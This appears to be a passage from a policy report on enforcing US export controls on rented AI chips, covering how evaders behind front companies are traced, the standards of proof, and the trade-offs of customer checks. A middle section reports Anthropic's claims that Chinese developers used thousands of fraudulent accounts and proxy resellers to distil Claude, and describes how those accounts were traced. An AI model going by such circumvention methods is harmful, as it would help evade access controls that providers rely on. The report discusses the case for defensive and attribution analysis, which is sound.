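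Providers have less reason to rely on this legal uncertainty, because BIS can refuse licences for new chips whatever a court decides about rented ones, and Nvidia and its sellers can refuse to supply a provider for almost any commercial reason. An Entity List designation does not require a violation. The uncertainty therefore weakens the threat of fines more than the threat of losing chips, and few providers will want to bring a test case.

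The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of the doubt about future cases. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* cites JPMorgan's view that implementing the bill could require US authorities to make Asian cloud providers verify their customers and obtain licences. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it then stalled in the Senate. Tom's Hardware reported in mid-November that about 31 days remained before the Senate was due to adjourn, and Singh's *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms* reported that the bill was still pending on November 27. If the Senate does not pass it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, the bill will lapse and have to go through both chambers again.

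## Keeping records that identify evaders later

Even if courts uphold the remote-access rule, BIS cannot punish the Shenzhen company until somebody finds out that it was using the Singapore firm's 800 chips.

### From the account to its owner

Suppose a tip leads an investigator to the Singapore firm's account. The provider's invoices identify the bank account that paid the rent, and the bank knows which company holds it. Company registers may lead from that company to a holding company and then to the parent in Shenzhen. In some cases the investigator also has to find out whether the parent was working for a state.

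Each link in this chain depends on different records:

| Link | Records that support it | Chance that the link is right | Chance that the chain is right so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account to payer | Invoices, card or bank details, cryptocurrency wallets | 99% | 99% |
| Payer to company | The bank's customer file, the signed contract, the company register | 95% | 94% |
| Company to beneficial owner | Share registers, loans, ownership declarations, log-in addresses | 80% | 75% |
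| Beneficial owner to state | Procurement contracts, military ties, intelligence reports | 60% | 45% |

The percentages are only illustrative. Each link's percentage assumes that the earlier links are right, so multiplying them gives the chance that the whole chain is right, which is 75 percent here. The investigator can be almost certain who paid and still have a one in four chance of naming the wrong owner. Perfect payment records would raise the overall chance only to 76 percent, while raising confidence in the ownership link from 80 to 95 percent would raise it to 89 percent.

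A provider has little evidence of who owns a customer unless it asked when the account opened and kept the answer. If a Singapore firm falsely declared in writing that nobody in China controlled it, prosecutors can later use the declaration to show that the violation was wilful.

Investigators often don't need to link an evader to a state, because the remote-access rule covers a commercial company in Shenzhen whether or not the Chinese government is involved. That link matters more in hacking cases, where a government has to decide whether to respond with criminal charges, sanctions or diplomacy.

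### How much proof each response needs

The evidence that justifies closing an account may fall far short of what a prosecutor needs:

| Response | Who decides | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Closing an account | The provider | Whatever its contract allows, often just suspicion |
| Restricting a foreign person's accounts under Executive Order 13984 | The Secretary of Commerce | "Reasonable grounds" for concluding that there is a pattern of abuse |
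| Adding a company to the Entity List | A committee of several departments | Reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the company threatens US security or foreign policy interests |
| Civil fine | BIS, after a hearing if the company contests it | More likely than not |
| Criminal complaint | A judge | Probable cause |
| Criminal conviction | Usually a jury | Beyond reasonable doubt |

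A 75 percent chance of having the right owner would justify closing the account and probably a civil fine, but not a conviction. A criminal complaint also requires much less proof than a conviction. In one Justice Department export-control case, the investigating agent wrote that the affidavit was "intended to show merely that there is sufficient probable cause". At trial, prosecutors would also have to show their evidence to the defendant, which may rule out intelligence that the government could use for an Entity List decision.

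A provider's records can also become evidence against it. A provider that writes down a red flag and then accepts the customer without resolving the flag has documented its own "knowledge". Ignoring damaging information may also count as an aggravating factor, according to official guidance quoted in a June 2026 letter to Nvidia that the Senate Banking Committee published. Providers might therefore prefer to write down less, but a legal duty to keep records takes away that choice.

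### Traces that a false name leaves

A customer hiding behind a front company still has to pay, log in and use the chips. Keeping that activity consistent with the false name for a year is harder than forging a certificate.

The Singapore firm might receive a transfer from the same Hong Kong company each month, shortly before the rent is due. Its administrators might log in from an IP address that the Shenzhen company uses elsewhere. The firm might also go quiet for a week in early October, when China is on holiday, which a Singapore firm has no obvious reason to do. The hours of the log-ins would not help tell the two companies apart, because Singapore and Shenzhen share a time zone. The firm might also share a payment card or an administrator with an account that investigators have already traced.

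Several weak traces can add up to strong evidence. Suppose the investigator has ten equally likely suspects, including the Shenzhen company. The log-in records contain an address that would appear in 60 percent of cases if the Shenzhen company were the owner and in 2 percent if it were not. The address is 30 times as likely if the company is the owner, which raises the chance that it is from 10 percent to 77 percent. A shared payment method that is equally strong evidence raises the chance to 99 percent.

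This calculation holds only if the traces are independent. If the Shenzhen company and a competitor both rent through the same reseller, the reseller's address and payment card may appear in both accounts. The investigator would then have two traces that identify the reseller and none that identifies the user.

### Accounts that Anthropic says it traced

The most detailed public example of such tracing comes from a company that sells access to AI models, not chips. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* claimed that three Chinese AI developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. They allegedly did this to train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and it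 says the developers used proxy services that resell access.

| Developer | Exchanges | Traces that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Shared payment methods and synchronised activity across accounts; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing that fitted the company's public product plans |

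Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in all three attributions, partly because in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. If it is right, tracing worked even though the accounts used false names. The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, so most of the evidence probably came from connections between them.

Outsiders cannot check the claim because Anthropic describes the traces without publishing them. The company also competes with the companies it accuses and uses the case to argue for export controls, which it has long supported. Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations.

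Anthropic made a similar accusation in a letter to two senators dated June 10, 2026, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Anthropic said operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, or about 26 per account per day. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Anthropic named a culprit within five days of the alleged campaign's end, presumably because it held most of the records itself and did not need a court's permission to search them.

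Naming the companies has had limited consequences. Anthropic says new accounts replaced the ones it banned, and one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Osmonbekov (2026) notes in Fortune that current export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale, so even solid proof may not lead to a penalty. The February accusations also did not prevent a larger campaign that Anthropic says began two months later, though it involved a different company.

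Anthropic could compare the requests themselves, whereas a provider that rents out chips normally sees payments, log-ins and usage but not what the customer is computing. Far fewer customers rent 800 chips than open an account to use an AI model, though, so investigators could examine each of these renters by hand.

### Getting to the records in time

Attribution has a time limit because, as Executive Order 13984 noted, hackers move on and destroy the evidence before officials can obtain it through legal process. Hackers can wipe a rented server but not the provider's invoices and log-in records, so requiring providers to keep these records puts part of the evidence out of the hackers' reach until the provider deletes it.

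Legal requests for records held abroad can be slow. A review group set up by President Obama reported in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for evidence. If an American request to Malaysia took as long, and investigators discovered the Singapore firm's deception six months after it closed its account, they would get the records 16 months after the closure. A provider that deletes its logs after 90 days would no longer have them. US banks must keep a customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes, which would leave plenty of time. Keeping records for longer also reduces honest customers' privacy.

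US law lets investigators require an American provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if they ask again, while they obtain a warrant or other court order. This helps only if they already know which account to ask about, and a provider in Malaysia may not have to comply.

Old records also help providers recognise an offender's next account, if providers can share them with one another. The order asked officials to recommend how providers could share information with one another and with the government, including whether they needed protection from lawsuits. Banks already have a legal channel for such sharing. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts more than 7,200 financial institutions registered to share information about suspected money laundering or terrorism. About 65,000 of the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports filed that year,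 or 1.4 percent, mentioned such sharing.

A fast channel between governments can make a large difference. FinCEN runs a programme that passes details of stolen payments to its counterparts abroad, who can freeze the money. Victims and their banks reported $362.6 million to it in fiscal 2025, and its partners froze half of that amount. No comparable channel exists for evidence held by compute providers, although a provider could preserve log-in records much more easily than a bank can recover money that has been transferred again.

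### The Megaspeed investigation

The Megaspeed case has moved much more slowly. The Singapore-based company rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and US officials suspect that it diverted some of them to China. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* gives the chronology from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments:

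- In 2024, the Commerce Department opened an investigation into possible export-control violations.
- In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Commerce agents and Singapore police also inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

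In November 2026, about two years after the investigation began, the departments were still referring to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

Investigators need to know where the chips went as well as who used them. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports, based on a New York Times investigation, that Megaspeed either made the chips available to Chinese companies or sent them on to China. Remote use was largely lawful or at least unsettled at the time, while shipping the chips to China without a licence was illegal, so even a perfect list of Megaspeed's customers would not prove a crime. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may have been sent on from there, and for that question customs papers and site visits matter more than customer records.

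In an October 2025 statement that Newsio reprinted from CNBC, Nvidia said its inquiry had found no reason to believe that anyone had diverted its products. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed four months earlier. These facts are compatible because a seller needs much less evidence to refuse a customer than to accuse that customer publicly.

The case also shows that a provider's records are of limited use when the provider is itself a suspect. Megaspeed would have little reason to record its own offences accurately, so investigators turned to its supplier. A front company that buys from an honest seller leaves records with that seller, whatever it does with its own.

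Outsiders learned little about the investigation at first, and it could not deter companies that did not know about it. After the New York Times report in October 2025, Senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed (Cherney, Reuters), although the department had opened its case the year before. Journalists had also used procurement papers, not provider records, to uncover Shenzhen University's rented chips.

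### How much investigators use bank reports

US investigators use the reports on suspicious activity and large cash transactions that banks and other businesses file with FinCEN. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies and found that more than 72 percent of their personnel had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018.

The newest figures come from the agencies themselves. Those for the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, appear in IRS (2026), and FinCEN's review gives the FBI's:

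| Measure, fiscal year 2025 | Share |
|---|---|
| IRS criminal cases in which investigators searched the reports | 94% |
| IRS criminal investigations with a report on the main subject | 88.6% |
| IRS criminal investigations that began with a report | 11.7% |
| Active FBI drug and organised crime investigations linked to a report | 47.6% |
| Active FBI complex financial crime investigations linked to a report | 38.8% |
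| Active FBI international terrorism investigations linked to a report | 15.1% |

The IRS figures suggest that the reports usually help investigators who already have a suspect. In about three quarters of IRS investigations, the main subject had been reported but the investigation began in some other way. Compute records would probably work similarly. They would seldom alert anyone to the Singapore firm, but after a tip from a former employee they could show who paid for the chips and who logged in.

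Two thirds of the main subjects in new IRS investigations had at least one cash report on file, but this does not show that the reports helped. Banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million such reports in fiscal 2025, most presumably about ordinary customers. A restaurant owner who hides income may well handle a lot of cash, and the reports would exist whether or not anyone learned from them.

FinCEN also surveyed people who search its database, and 90 percent of about 1,400 respondents said the data helped them identify new leads. FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the survey less useful. GAO later surveyed all 327 agencies with direct access to cash reports, and 60 percent responded. According to a 2022 GAO report, law enforcement agencies mostly do not track how useful bank reports are, so FinCEN has little information on how the reports affect case outcomes. The figures show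 that investigators use bank reports widely, but they don't measure how many offenders would have escaped without them.

The system banks use to help investigators find a suspect's accounts would be particularly useful for compute. Investigators with credible evidence against a named person can ask financial institutions, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for them. In fiscal 2025, investigators made 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects and received 64,259 positive responses, or about nine per subject. With a similar system for compute, an investigator who had identified the Singapore firm's payer could ask every provider whether the same payer was funding other accounts.

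### When the name belongs to somebody else

SIM-card registration is a less encouraging precedent. Many countries require buyers of prepaid SIM cards to register their identity so that police can trace calls. Mexico introduced such a register in 2009, partly to combat extortion and kidnapping, and repealed it three years later.

*The Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Card Users* (2013), by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, cites a Mexican policy assessment which found that the country's SIM register had not helped to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it targeted. Extortion calls rose 40 percent and kidnappings 8 percent between 2009 and 2010. The policy had assumed that criminals would use SIM cards registered to themselves or their accomplices, but they could use cards registered to other people. Thousands of sales agents could not reliably check customers' details,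 and a false registration could lead the police to an innocent person.

The operators had to pay for registration, so their association was not a neutral judge. Violence was increasing in Mexico for other reasons, so the rise in crime is weak evidence against the register. The finding that the register did not help investigations is more relevant to attribution.

A criminal can buy a prepaid SIM card for cash, make a few calls and throw it away, so if the registered name is false, investigators may have little else to follow. Renting 800 chips for a year leaves more evidence, because it requires months of log-ins and large payments through banks, which run their own identity checks. A hacker who rents one server for a weekend on a stolen card is closer to the SIM card buyer. Providers that want to help investigators trace him would do better to preserve log-in records than to ask for another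 identity document.

### When better detection weakens deterrence

False registrations can also weaken deterrence by making investigators doubt their evidence. The chance of identification depends partly on how many other companies investigators have reason to suspect, although the decision rule treats it as a fixed number, p.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem for cyberattacks. Several potential attackers face one defender, who gets an imperfect signal of whether an attack took place and who was responsible. The defender wants to punish the attacker but loses something by punishing an innocent party. The defender can miss an attack, see one that never happened, or blame the wrong attacker. In 1998, for example, the US Defense Department at first attributed intrusions into its networks to Iraq and sent a strike team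 to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

In Baliga and colleagues' model, an attacker attacks if its gain exceeds the extra chance of punishment that the attack brings, with the size of the punishment set to 1. The defender punishes a suspect if it is sure enough that the suspect is guilty. If one attacker becomes more active, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others attack more often. Baliga and colleagues cite the 2018 Winter Olympics, when, according to American authorities, Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses to direct suspicion at North Korea.

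They illustrate the danger of better detection with an example in which Iran is the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. The same numbers work for BIS and two Chinese companies, A and B, that might rent chips through fronts. In each period, A has a one-in-three chance of an opportunity to evade, B has the same chance, and otherwise neither has one. BIS punishes a company only if it is more than 75 percent sure of its guilt. Evasion leaves one of two traces or none:

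| Company that evades | No trace | Trace 1 | Trace 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, before detection improves | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| A, after detection improves | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B, before and after | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A's gain from evading equals the full penalty 80 percent of the time and half the penalty otherwise. B's gain equals the full penalty 50 percent of the time and a quarter of the penalty otherwise.

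Before the improvement, Trace 2 can come only from B, so BIS punishes B whenever it finds that trace. Trace 1 could come from either company, but the chance that A left it is

(0.8 × 2/3) / (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 76 percent,

just enough for BIS to punish A. A therefore faces a two-in-three chance of punishment and B a one-in-three chance. Both evade only when their gain is high, A in 80 percent of its opportunities and B in 50 percent.

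Suppose BIS gets better at detecting A, so that every evasion by A leaves a trace, but the additional traces look like B's. The chance that B left Trace 2 falls from 100 to 38 percent, so BIS stops punishing B, and B starts to evade at every opportunity. Because B now evades more, the chance that A left Trace 1 falls from 76 to 62 percent, and BIS stops punishing A too. Both companies then evade whenever they can, and the chance of an evasion in any period rises from 43 to 67 percent.

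Accepting weaker evidence would solve only part of the problem. If BIS punished anyone it was more than 60 percent sure had evaded, A would again face a two-in-three chance of punishment, but B would still escape punishment and evade at every opportunity. The chance of an evasion would be 60 percent.

For compute, this is an argument against systems that flag more suspicious accounts without helping to find their owners. Many Chinese companies may rent through the same few resellers, and Anthropic says that proxy services mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. More warnings about these resellers and proxies could make it harder to blame any one company. Tracing beneficial owners avoids the problem if it ties the newly detected evasions to the right company. Baliga and colleagues also find that reducing false alarms always helps, as does improving detection without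 changing the quality of identification.

Pursuing certainty can also backfire. In another of the paper's examples, a single attacker evades in 25 percent of its opportunities. The defender then discovers a mark that only this attacker leaves, but detects it only some of the time. When the mark is missing, the defender has more reason to doubt that the attacker was responsible and punishes less often. The attacker then evades in 33 percent of its opportunities. For BIS, the mark might be a log-in address that only the Shenzhen company uses. BIS would have to avoid treating the address's absence as a sign of innocence.

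These results depend on the attackers knowing roughly how good the defender's information is, and on the defender deciding about punishment only after seeing the evidence. Deterrence improves if the defender can commit in advance to a response, although Baliga and colleagues argue that it may be better to punish less after especially ambiguous evidence. BIS could follow that advice by announcing that it will always act when payment and ownership records point to the same company, and by treating a suspicious account with no identifiable owner as a reason to close it without penalising anyone.

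## Where the goals conflict

Closing a suspicious account, even without penalising anyone, stops the provider from recording what its user does. A measure that improves blocking can therefore weaken attribution, and the other goals can also conflict with one another.

### Closing an account or watching it

Suppose the Malaysian provider notices that the Singapore firm's rent comes from a subsidiary of the Shenzhen company. If the provider closes the account, the Shenzhen company loses its 800 chips that day, but it also learns that it has been found out and can build its next front more carefully. If the provider leaves the account open, investigators see more payments and log-ins, but the company's work continues.

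FinCEN's *Requests by Law Enforcement for Financial Institutions to Maintain Accounts* (2007) advises US banks to ask for a written request if investigators want a suspicious account kept open. The request should state its purpose, such as monitoring, and cover no more than six months, although investigators can ask again. The bank may refuse, but if it agrees, it must continue to report suspicious activity. A bank that learns from a subpoena that an account is under investigation should contact the investigators before deciding what to do. Guidance from NCUA (2021), the US credit union regulator, adds that nobody should criticise an institution solely for keeping such an account open or for closing it.

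Whether to watch an account instead of blocking it depends on how much more investigators would learn. Suppose they have a 75 percent chance of naming the right owner now, and six more months of records would raise it to 89 percent. Watching would add 14 percentage points but allow six more months of use, so it is worthwhile only if naming the owner is worth more than preventing about 43 months of use (6 / 0.14).

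That assumes that closing the account stops the company. If the company would find another provider within a month, closing the account saves at most one month of use, and naming the owner has to be worth only about seven months of use. Civic Research Institute's *When Law Enforcement Requests That a Suspicious Account Remain Open* (2007) describes investigators making this argument to a bank, saying the customer would probably move its money offshore, where nobody could monitor it.

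Compute providers appear to have no equivalent guidance. A provider that keeps serving a customer it knows to be a front has the "knowledge" that BIS needs to punish it, so it would presumably want BIS's written permission first. Investigators could also ask the provider to cut the customer from 800 chips to 100. They could still watch its payments and log-ins, and in six months it would get only about as much computing as it previously got in three weeks, though the cut might warn the customer.

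The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) proposed making American providers verify foreign customers. If providers could not verify a customer, they could have refused it or monitored it while they kept trying. But they would have had to end their relationship within 30 days with a foreign reseller that had no identification programme or showed signs of malicious activity, which could also have ended investigators' view of the reseller's other customers. Government bans on particular foreign users would have taken effect 30 days after publication, giving each target a month to move, though the Secretary of Commerce would have had to consider the effect on investigations before choosing a ban.

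### Users who move to providers without records

Strict checks can have a similar effect across a whole market. Suppose 100 forbidden customers first apply to well-run providers, which refuse 20 of them under lenient checks and 80 under strict checks. Investigators later identify 30 percent of the customers whom the well-run providers accepted, but none of those who went to a provider without records. They therefore identify 24 customers under lenient checks and 6 under strict checks.

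| Refused customers who find a provider without records | Lenient checks: get access | Lenient checks: identified | Strict checks: get access | Strict checks: identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 24 | 20 | 6 |
| Half | 90 | 24 | 60 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 24 | 100 | 6 |

If refused customers have nowhere else to go, strict checks keep out 60 more customers. If all of them can move to another provider, strict checks block nobody and lead to 18 fewer identifications. In the middle case, strict checks keep out 30 more customers, but the chance of identifying those who get access falls from 27 to 10 percent, which also weakens deterrence.

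Industry comments on the proposal predicted that many customers would move to foreign providers. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, says that foreign providers generally do not verify identities and that Chinese cloud companies sell below cost in emerging markets. The Chamber represents companies that would lose business, and it does not estimate how many customers would leave.

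Someone who needs 800 H100s cannot move to a provider that keeps no records as easily as a hacker who needs one ordinary server, because such a provider will have trouble buying chips under the remote-access rule. It can still rent out the chips it already has or offer Chinese ones.

### Fines that make reports useless

Governments can also require providers to report suspicious customers and fine those that don't. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts studied this arrangement in banking and showed that raising the fine improves the reports up to a point, beyond which further increases make them worthless. The example below applies his model to a compute provider, with invented numbers.

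The provider has 100 accounts, 10 of which are fronts. Monitoring flags 90 percent of the fronts and 10 percent of the honest accounts, so it flags 18 accounts, 9 of which are fronts. Only one of the other 82 is a front.

The provider cannot fit everything it knows into a short report, so investigators learn only whether it filed one. They then choose how hard to look at each account. Their effort I is the chance that they discover the truth, and it costs kI². If an account has a chance q of being a front, and exposing a front is worth v, they do best by choosing

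I = qv / 2k

With v = 2k, the best effort equals q. Investigators who receive reports on the 18 accounts therefore have a 50 percent chance of discovering the truth about each, and a one in 82 chance for each of the other accounts. They expose about 4.5 fronts.

The provider pays a fine F if investigators expose a front that it did not report, but pays nothing for reporting an honest customer. Suppose filing a report and monitoring an account each cost 1 unit. An account without a warning has a 1/82 chance of being a front, and investigators have a 1/82 chance of exposing a front, so the expected fine for not reporting the account is F/6,724. If F is above 6,724, reporting the account costs less than staying silent, so the provider reports everyone.

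The fine, F, must also be high enough to make monitoring worthwhile. Monitoring and the resulting reports cost an average of 1.18 per account. They save the provider a fine when an account is a front with a warning, as 9 percent are, and investigators would otherwise have exposed it, which has a 1 in 82 chance. The average saving per account, F × 0.09 × 1/82, exceeds 1.18 when F is above about 1,075.

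| Fine | What the provider does | Fronts exposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Does not monitor or report | 1 of 10 |
| 1,075 to 6,724 | Reports the 18 accounts with a warning | 4.5 of 10 |
| Above 6,724 | Reports all 100 accounts | 1 of 10 |

When the provider reports every customer, investigators know only that one account in ten is a front, which they would know without any reports. This is worse than having no fine, because the provider has also paid for monitoring and paperwork.

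If a report costs $100 of staff time, the range of penalties that would produce useful reports is roughly $107,500 to $672,400. Slack, Duffy and colleagues give the maximum civil penalty under the 2024 proposal as $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*. For the Singapore firm's contract, that would again be $70 million, about 100 times the top of the range. Actual fines are usually lower, and the range depends on the invented inputs, but a penalty set to deter a provider from helping evaders can easily be too high to get useful reports from that provider.

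Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report, which would discourage providers from reporting honest customers. He writes that Becker's argument for severe penalties applies to offenders, whereas banks are honest informants. A compute provider may be either, so one option is to keep heavy penalties for providers that knowingly help an evader and impose light ones for an honest failure to report. The 2024 proposal partly did this by reserving criminal penalties mainly for intentional violations.

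The evidence from banking is mixed. Takáts finds that American fines and reports rose over about ten years while prosecutions for money laundering fell. His model predicts this, but prosecutions could have fallen for other reasons. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares Italian banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities took action afterwards, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Inspectors can see whether a bank monitors its customers well, whereas a fine for missed cases encourages it to report more of them. Inspections may therefore also be the better way to oversee compute providers.

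### Watching behaviour instead of checking identity

The Chamber preferred the 2024 proposal's exemption for providers with an approved anti-abuse programme, and wanted the department to drop the identity checks or greatly narrow them. SIIA (2024), a software-industry association, made a similar request with other trade groups.

Voci repeats the industry's objection about stolen identities and adds that attackers move quickly. According to figures he cites from the security company CrowdStrike, attackers in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes to spread from the first machine they broke into, and the fastest took two minutes. Software that detects unusual behaviour might stop them in that time, but checking the customer's name months earlier would not.

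The two approaches do well against different users:

| Forbidden user | Identity checks | Abuse-prevention programme |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker with a stolen card | May catch the false name; otherwise the records name the card's owner | May notice the attack and close the account, but learns little about who was behind it |
| Hacker who takes over an honest customer's account | Usually find nothing, because the real customer passed | May notice the change in behaviour |
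| Shenzhen company training a model through the Singapore firm | May find the real owner | Probably finds nothing, because training a model is normal use |

The exemption would probably improve the blocking of hackers but weaken attribution somewhat. For export controls, it would weaken both, because the violation lies in who owns the customer, and the customer's behaviour may be ordinary.

An exempt provider would still have had some duties to investigators. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024), the department would also have considered whether the provider cooperated with investigations. The department asked for comments on better logging as a possible condition. Exempt providers might therefore have kept better records of what an account did and worse records of who owned it. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition doubted that the exemption would spare anyone much work, because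 the warning signs a programme had to consider included suspicious identity information, which a provider could notice only if it collected identity information.

As a fallback, the Chamber proposed limiting identity checks to customers from countries of concern, or at least exempting those from allies and free-trade partners. Singapore has a free-trade agreement with the United States, so the Singapore firm would have been exempt. Exemptions by country save honest customers a lot of trouble, but an evader can exploit them by registering a front company in an exempt country.

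### Published thresholds

The 2024 proposal also said that the department would publish the technical conditions under which providers had to report a foreign customer's AI training. The Chamber asked for narrow conditions, such as 10^26 operations on export-controlled chips within three months. It argued that providers can normally see only how much compute a customer uses, on which chips and for how long. It also argued that without a time limit, providers would report customers who had slowly reached the total through other work.

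A customer would need about 13,000 H100s running at peak speed to pass that threshold in 90 days. A customer with 12,000 could train the same model in 98 days and would go unreported. Because the figures are published, honest developers know what their duties are, but anyone who wants to avoid being reported also knows what size to stay below.

Using more compute to run a model can also make up, within limits, for using less to train it, as Goemans, Altman and colleagues explain in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026). They report that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. A developer that stays below a training compute threshold may therefore lose less capability than the threshold suggests.

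American banks must report cash transactions above a published threshold of $10,000, and since 1996 they have also had to report whatever they consider "suspicious". Takáts notes that the government deliberately left that word vague so that launderers could not rely on simple rules to avoid a report. Several deposits just below $10,000 can look suspicious, and so could a company that never rents more than 750 H100s when the limit is 757.

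Vague duties push honest firms towards excessive caution. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition complained that the 2024 proposal told providers to assess risk without saying how much checking was enough, and that careful firms would therefore demand documents from everybody. A published threshold for full checks, with unannounced spot checks below it, would give honest providers a clear minimum and leave evaders less sure of going unnoticed.

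### Objections on cost and privacy

The coalition, whose members are mostly small or medium-sized companies, compared two estimates of the time and money needed to check a customer. The Commerce Department expected 20 minutes and $39. A 2022 survey of banks by Fenergo, which sells compliance software, found 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500. One coalition member thought a smaller provider would need a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up a programme.

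For a provider with 1,000 new customers a year, the checks would cost $39,000 on the department's estimate and at least $500,000 on the survey's. Even $39 is nearly four months' revenue from a server that rents for $10 a month, while $4,500 is about 0.01 percent of the Singapore firm's $35 million contract. The cost objection is therefore strong for ordinary servers and weak for large orders of AI chips.

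Privacy groups object to providers storing customer data. Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) argues that providers would have to question Americans as well to find out who was foreign, and that hackers would target the resulting files. It adds that police can already get customer data with a warrant, though a warrant cannot produce a name the provider never recorded. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition points to people under repressive governments who depend on anonymous internet services. A provider that could not verify them might have to turn them away.

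Evidence from banking gives some support to these worries. Judge and Kashyap (2024) write that the US anti-money-laundering system plays a pivotal role in law enforcement but is expensive and can impinge on civil liberties, often in ways that are not apparent.

Supporters have several replies. The Bureau of Industry and Security believed that many providers already collected most of the data it wanted. The original order had listed national identification numbers, but the bureau dropped them as burdensome and unnecessary. It would also have required a way for honest customers who failed the checks to resolve the problem. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) notes that officials could call the rules narrowly targeted, because only a handful of foreign companies could afford to train the most advanced models.

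That last reply holds for the reports on AI training but not for the identity checks, which would have covered every foreign customer, including those on free trials. Allison and Triolo also suggest a less intrusive system, in which developers report to their own governments, which share selected information. This would ease allies' worries about American access to their companies' data. But Singapore would have to discover that the firm belonged to a company in Shenzhen, and be willing to tell Washington.

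### Which goal each record serves

One way to judge the privacy objection is to ask of each item what a provider would lose by deleting it:

| Stored item | Goal it serves | Case for keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal name and beneficial owner | Blocking, attribution | Strong for large orders of AI chips |
| Source of payment | Attribution | Strong, and providers need it for billing anyway |
| Log-in addresses with dates | Attribution | Strong for a limited time |
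| How the provider verified the customer and settled any discrepancy | Attribution, deterrence | Strong, because it can show who lied |
| Image of a passport | Attribution, if the passport was forged | Weak once the provider has recorded the result of the check |
| Identity details of customers confirmed as American | None under a rule on foreign customers | None, unless ownership changes |
| Developer's own cybersecurity practices | None of the four | None as part of a customer check |

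Delay needs no stored data, because the effort of answering the questions slows an evader down. Blocking needs the data while the provider decides and whenever it repeats the check. Only attribution, and the deterrence that depends on it, can justify keeping records after an account closes.

The 2024 proposal would have required providers to keep customer records for two years so that police had time to request them. That would cover the 16 months an investigator might need to get records from Malaysia. The department also asked whether providers should have to delete the data of accounts that only Americans own and use. Deletion would partly address the privacy objection without weakening the checks on foreign customers for any of the four goals.

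Small anonymous accounts are the hardest case. Exempting them from identity checks would protect dissidents and weaken export controls very little, because small accounts use little compute. But the exemption would also cover hackers, who rent small servers too. Providers could ask customers with small accounts for no documents and still keep their payment and log-in records for a few months, which could help investigators trace an attack.

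## Whether common evasion shows that the checks have failed

Hackers with stolen cards and companies behind fronts will get past some customer checks, perhaps most of them. It is tempting to conclude that the checks are pointless. The argument runs like this:

1. Customer checks are worth having only if they stop most forbidden customers.
2. Most forbidden customers who try to get access succeed.
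3. So the checks are not worth having.

The first premise is about all forbidden customers, including companies that drop their plans before applying, but the second is only about those who try. The argument is valid only if the first premise reads "only if they stop most of those who try". That version is harder to believe, because it ignores anyone the checks discourage from trying.

Concluding from common evasion that the checks have failed also treats blocking as the only goal. By that standard, a company has evaded the checks successfully even if it gets its chips half a year late and pays extra, or if investigators identify it a year later. Blocking may be all that matters where a single successful evasion does irreparable harm, but this is not the case when restricted companies rent chips to train commercial models.

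### One hundred possible evaders

Suppose that 100 companies want more compute than the rules allow and consider evading them. The numbers are invented:

| What happens | Companies | Goal achieved | Who could count them |
|---|---|---|---|
| They give up before applying | 40 | Deterrence, or delay if the price put them off | Nobody |
| Every provider they try refuses them | 6 | Blocking | Providers, if they recognise the applicant |
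| They get in, and investigators later identify them | 15 | Attribution | Investigators |
| They get in, and nobody identifies them | 39 | Perhaps delay | Nobody |

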